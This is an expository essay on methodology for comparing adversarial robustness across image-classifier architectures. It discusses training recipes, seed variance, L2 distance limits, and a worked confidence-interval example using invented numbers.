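Training every network with the same recipe does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a recipe that suits one architecture can fail on another. With the standard augmentation for transformers, adversarial training of DeiT-S collapsed to about 4 per cent robust accuracy under a five-step attack. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised this to about 44 per cent. With ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under a 100-step attack. ResNet-50 collapsed when trained with the transformers' optimiser.

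I distrust the reasoning in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), which trained every model with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe so that any difference "can only be attributed to the architecture difference".

The recipe came from one of the two architecture families being compared. That study examined unusual and corrupted images rather than attacks, but the same problem applies when comparing robustness to attacks.

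There are two fair ways to compare architectures. Training them all with a shared recipe shows what happens when someone swaps the architecture inside an existing training pipeline. Tuning each one separately, with equal effort, shows which can be made more robust. *RobustART* (2021) used a shared recipe for many ImageNet architectures. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) object in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* that shared settings leave the networks less robust than they could be. Separate tuning is the better test of whether an architecture is inherently more robust, since a shared recipe can hide what a design is capable of.

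### Depth and width under one recipe

Comparing architectures within one family avoids much of this difficulty. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) started from WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network with three stages of five blocks each. The study gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training, using perturbations of L∞ size 8/255.

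The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 54.0 per cent, compared with 51.4 for the standard design, which has twice as many parameters and came 45th. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points depending on where the blocks were. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and narrowing that stage helped similarly. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because extra depth and width let the output change faster as the input changes, and the last stage affects this most directly.

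The standard network appears twice in the results, with 51.4 per cent in the depth experiment and 52.0 in the width experiment. The best narrowed network also appears twice, with 54.3 and 55.0. If these are separate training runs, which seems likely, retraining alone changes the result by 0.6 or 0.7 points. The top five depth settings span 1.1 points, so their order means little, and the best result from 125 runs will usually be partly due to chance.

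A stronger attack also reduced the gain. Huang and colleagues scaled up the narrowed design and compared it with an ordinary WideResNet of about the same size. The advantage was 2.3 points under the 20-step attack but 0.9 under AutoAttack. With two other adversarial training methods, it was 1.6 and 1.3 points under AutoAttack, and a VGG network changed in the same way gained 0.8. Because the gains recurred, the effect is probably real, but one or two points is a better estimate of its size than the headline 2.6.

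### The random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of its training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. They gave a verifier five minutes per image to prove that no L∞ change of up to 0.007 could alter the label. It succeeded on 54.3 per cent of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

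The 28.9-point spread between networks partly reflects the perturbation size at which it was measured. The average certified share falls from 81.6 per cent at 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, about 30 points for each 0.001, so the spread corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in distance, or 14 per cent. This conversion is rough, and some of the spread may come from how easy each network is to verify. Still, 14 per cent is large compared with the differences among the four ordinary networks of 2014, whose average distances all lay within 17 per cent of one another.

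More test images would not have solved the problem. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and found that networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of about 0.96 or more, except on pictures of the surface of Mars, where the correlation was much weaker. The attack's randomness matters far less. *RobustBench* (2020) repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models and got very similar results. Spare computing time is therefore better used to train more copies of each network than to attack the same copy again.

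### Convolutions, attention and state-space models

Liu and colleagues compared 55 ImageNet models using whole robustness curves. Adversarial training worked much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and the best architecture, the Swin Transformer, still classified more than 60 per cent of images correctly at an L∞ perturbation size of 4/255. They also explain that two earlier studies disagreed about transformers because they tested different perturbation sizes.

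Differences in training may account for part of that lead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four adversarially trained ImageNet models that use the same attack settings as Liu and colleagues' software platform. The ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule with an older optimiser, while the two transformers and ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, were trained for 300 epochs with stronger augmentation. A gap between the ResNet and the others therefore reflects both architecture and training.

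When each network is tuned separately, convolutional designs do at least as well as attention-based ones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets, using two adversarial training losses and three fine-tuning schedules. It optimised the settings separately for each of the 1,440 configurations. With the longest schedule, a convolutional network came first on every dataset. ConvNeXt-base ranked first overall, with an average accuracy of 66 per cent over clean images, common corruptions and attacks in three norms, followed by a hybrid of convolution and attention with 62 per cent. No purely attention-based network reached the top three in any size class.

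This is the best-controlled recent comparison across families, but the networks had different pretraining. Each also had the same computing budget for tuning, so slower networks had fewer trials. Of the two losses used, TRADES, which penalises changes in the output under attack, helped convolutional and hybrid networks more than attention-based ones. A study using only the other loss would have found a smaller gap.

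State-space models, a newer family, read an image as a sequence of patches and carry a running summary from one patch to the next. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked ordinarily trained ImageNet models with a single gradient step at 8/255. The smallest VMamba, a state-space model, had 42.9 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 28.9 for the smallest Swin. Among the largest versions, Swin had the higher accuracy, 54.8 per cent compared with 51.2. With 20 attack steps, almost every model fell close to zero, so the single-step figures mostly measure how the networks respond to a weak attack.

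Malik and colleagues then fine-tuned VMamba, Swin and ViT, the original vision transformer, with the same adversarial training. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, VMamba was the most robust and ViT the least. But on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, ViT was more robust than VMamba.

Transformers can also be harder to train, and their robustness can be harder to measure. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that every adversarial training method did worse on the transformer ViT-B/16, and attributes this to noisy gradients. If that is right, the same noise would also make gradient-based attacks less effective, so the smallest perturbations they find would be larger.

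Differences between architecture families therefore remain in individual experiments with matched training, but no family is consistently the most robust across datasets, losses and training recipes. None of these matched comparisons measured minimal distances. Scionis and colleagues did measure them, but their models came from many groups that had used different training methods. The question that Gu and Rigazio asked in 2014 still has no direct answer here for modern architectures.

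### When a longer distance is too long

All these comparisons treat a longer distance as better, which is right only while the picture keeps its meaning. If an attacker changes a 9 until people read it as a 4, a classifier that still labels it "9" is wrong, but a distance score counts the unchanged prediction as robustness. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied such cases, where the true label changes but the model's label does not, as invariance-based adversarial examples.

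On MNIST, the problem arises at distances that have been measured for networks. Turning nine white pixels black is an L2 change of √9 = 3, and nine pixels may be enough to open the loop of a small 9. The contractive networks of 2014 had average distances of 2.9 to 3.0.

Some of the limit follows from geometry. Take two images of different digits, x and y, that a classifier labels correctly, with minimal distances d(x) and d(y). Every point closer to x than d(x) has x's label, and every point closer to y than d(y) has y's label. The two regions can't overlap, so

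d(x) + d(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖.

For the MNIST pair that Risse and colleagues found to be only 3.03 apart, the two distances can therefore average at most about 1.5. Most pairs are farther apart, so the average over the dataset can be higher, but people may stop recognising a digit well before it has been changed into the nearest real image of a different digit.

One remedy is to cap d, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, at a size h where people still agree on the original label. The score is then the mean of min(d, h), which is the area under the robustness curve from 0 to h. Keeping the original prediction under perturbations larger than h doesn't raise this score. Choosing h takes human judgement, and a single h for a whole dataset is crude, because some digits can be turned into other digits with smaller changes.

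### L2 distance and what people see

L2 distance doesn't depend on where the changed pixels are, so it often fails to match how different two images look. If a vertical white stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall moves one pixel to the side, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, an L2 change of √40 ≈ 6.3. That is more than twice the average adversarial distance of the ordinary 2014 networks, yet the digit looks the same. The nine-pixel change that might turn a 9 into a 4 is less than half as large in L2.

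Measures built to match human vision rank image changes differently. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to two images, and a higher value means a greater visible difference. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for adversarial changes with an L∞ size of 8/255, and 0.074 for a non-adversarial change, cropping two pixels and resizing. Some of the adversarial changes were still visible on close inspection.

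How a perturbation is arranged matters even when its norm stays within the same limit. *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limited how much an L1 attack could change any single pixel value, which spread the perturbation over more of the image. At the settings chosen for ImageNet, the median LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference, fell by 68 per cent for one attack and 38 per cent for another. These results are for L1 and a learned measure, not for L2 and human observers, but L2 also ignores where in the image the changes are.

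*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) defends such norms as a good compromise between simplicity, mathematical tractability and practicality. For L2 in particular, the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's prediction has an exact formula, and randomized smoothing provides robustness certificates. Anyone can also recompute an L2 distance without choosing a perceptual model, which an attack might fool along with the classifier.

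A better argument for L2 than convenience is that a very small L2 change can't do much to a picture, so a classifier that fails under one has a real fault, even if L2 has other shortcomings. This justifies using L2 for short distances, but it gives no reason to prefer an average distance of 3.0 to one of 2.7 on MNIST, where some changes of that size alter the digit.

### Two models, worked through

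Suppose someone wants to know whether architecture B has longer L2 distances than architecture A. A sound comparison could go like this:

1. Give both architectures the same training data and the same tuning budget, and train several copies of each with different seeds.
2. Choose the test images before attacking anything, and use the same ones for every copy.
3. Attack every copy with the same ensemble of minimum-norm attacks, and keep the shortest distance found for each image. Count an image the network already misclassifies as zero.
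4. Report the clean accuracy, the attack's success rate and the whole robustness curve beside the mean.
5. Calculate confidence intervals for the difference, over images and over seeds.

For step 3, the L2 ensemble of Scionis and colleagues is a reasonable choice. With 12,000 passes per image, its optimality score was between 98.4 and 99.95 per cent on every model that wasn't used to design it. It combines ALMA, two versions of APGD and another gradient method. It leaves out DDN, which ranked first for L2 in AttackBench, presumably because DDN would add little to the combined results of the other attacks.

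All the numbers below are invented. They are the distances for eight images and one trained copy of each architecture, and every attack succeeded.

| Image | A | B | Difference, B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 1.85 | 2.05 | 0.20 |

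The differences have a standard deviation of 0.093. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 0.033. For eight pairs, the 95 per cent interval extends 2.365 standard errors to either side of the mean (the multiplier comes from the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom), so it is

0.20 ± 2.365 × 0.033, or 0.12 to 0.28.

Pairing makes this interval narrow. Some images are far from the boundary for both networks and others are close for both, and subtracting within each image removes that variation. Treating the columns as two unrelated samples gives a standard error of 0.41 and an interval from −0.68 to 1.08, from which we could conclude almost nothing.

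B's robustness curve is never below A's, because every difference is positive. At a perturbation size of 1.5, robust accuracy is 75 per cent for B and 62.5 per cent for A. But part of B's lead in mean distance may come from perturbations large enough to change people's labels, where robustness no longer matters. If those labels start to change at 2.5, capping every distance at 2.5 gives means of 1.75 for A and 1.875 for B, and the lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.125.

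So far the evidence concerns two trained networks, not two architectures. Suppose that five copies of each, measured on the same eight images, have these invented averages:

- A: 1.85, 2.02, 1.78, 1.98, 1.87 (mean 1.90)
- B: 2.05, 1.90, 2.12, 1.88, 2.05 (mean 2.00)

Copies with the same seed number in different architectures have no natural connection, so pairing doesn't help here. The variances are 0.00965 and 0.01095, and the standard error of the difference is √((0.00965 + 0.01095)/5) = 0.064. With about eight degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.306, and the interval is

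0.10 ± 2.306 × 0.064, or −0.05 to 0.25.

The first copy of B clearly has longer distances than the first copy of A on these images, but five copies of each don't establish that B is the more robust architecture. With the same spread, ten copies of each would narrow the interval to about 0.10 ± 0.095, just enough to exclude zero. This interval also treats the eight images as fixed. Resampling both the images and the copies many times would show how much the difference varies when the images change too, but this needs far more than eight images and preferably more than five copies.

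Neither interval accounts for bias in the attack. B's first copy leads by 11 per cent, so the lead would disappear if the attack overshot by 11 per cent more on B than on A. Doubling the number of passes and adding a different kind of attack would test this. If the distances for B then fall by more than those for A, the original gap arose at least partly because the attack failed to find the nearest adversarial examples.
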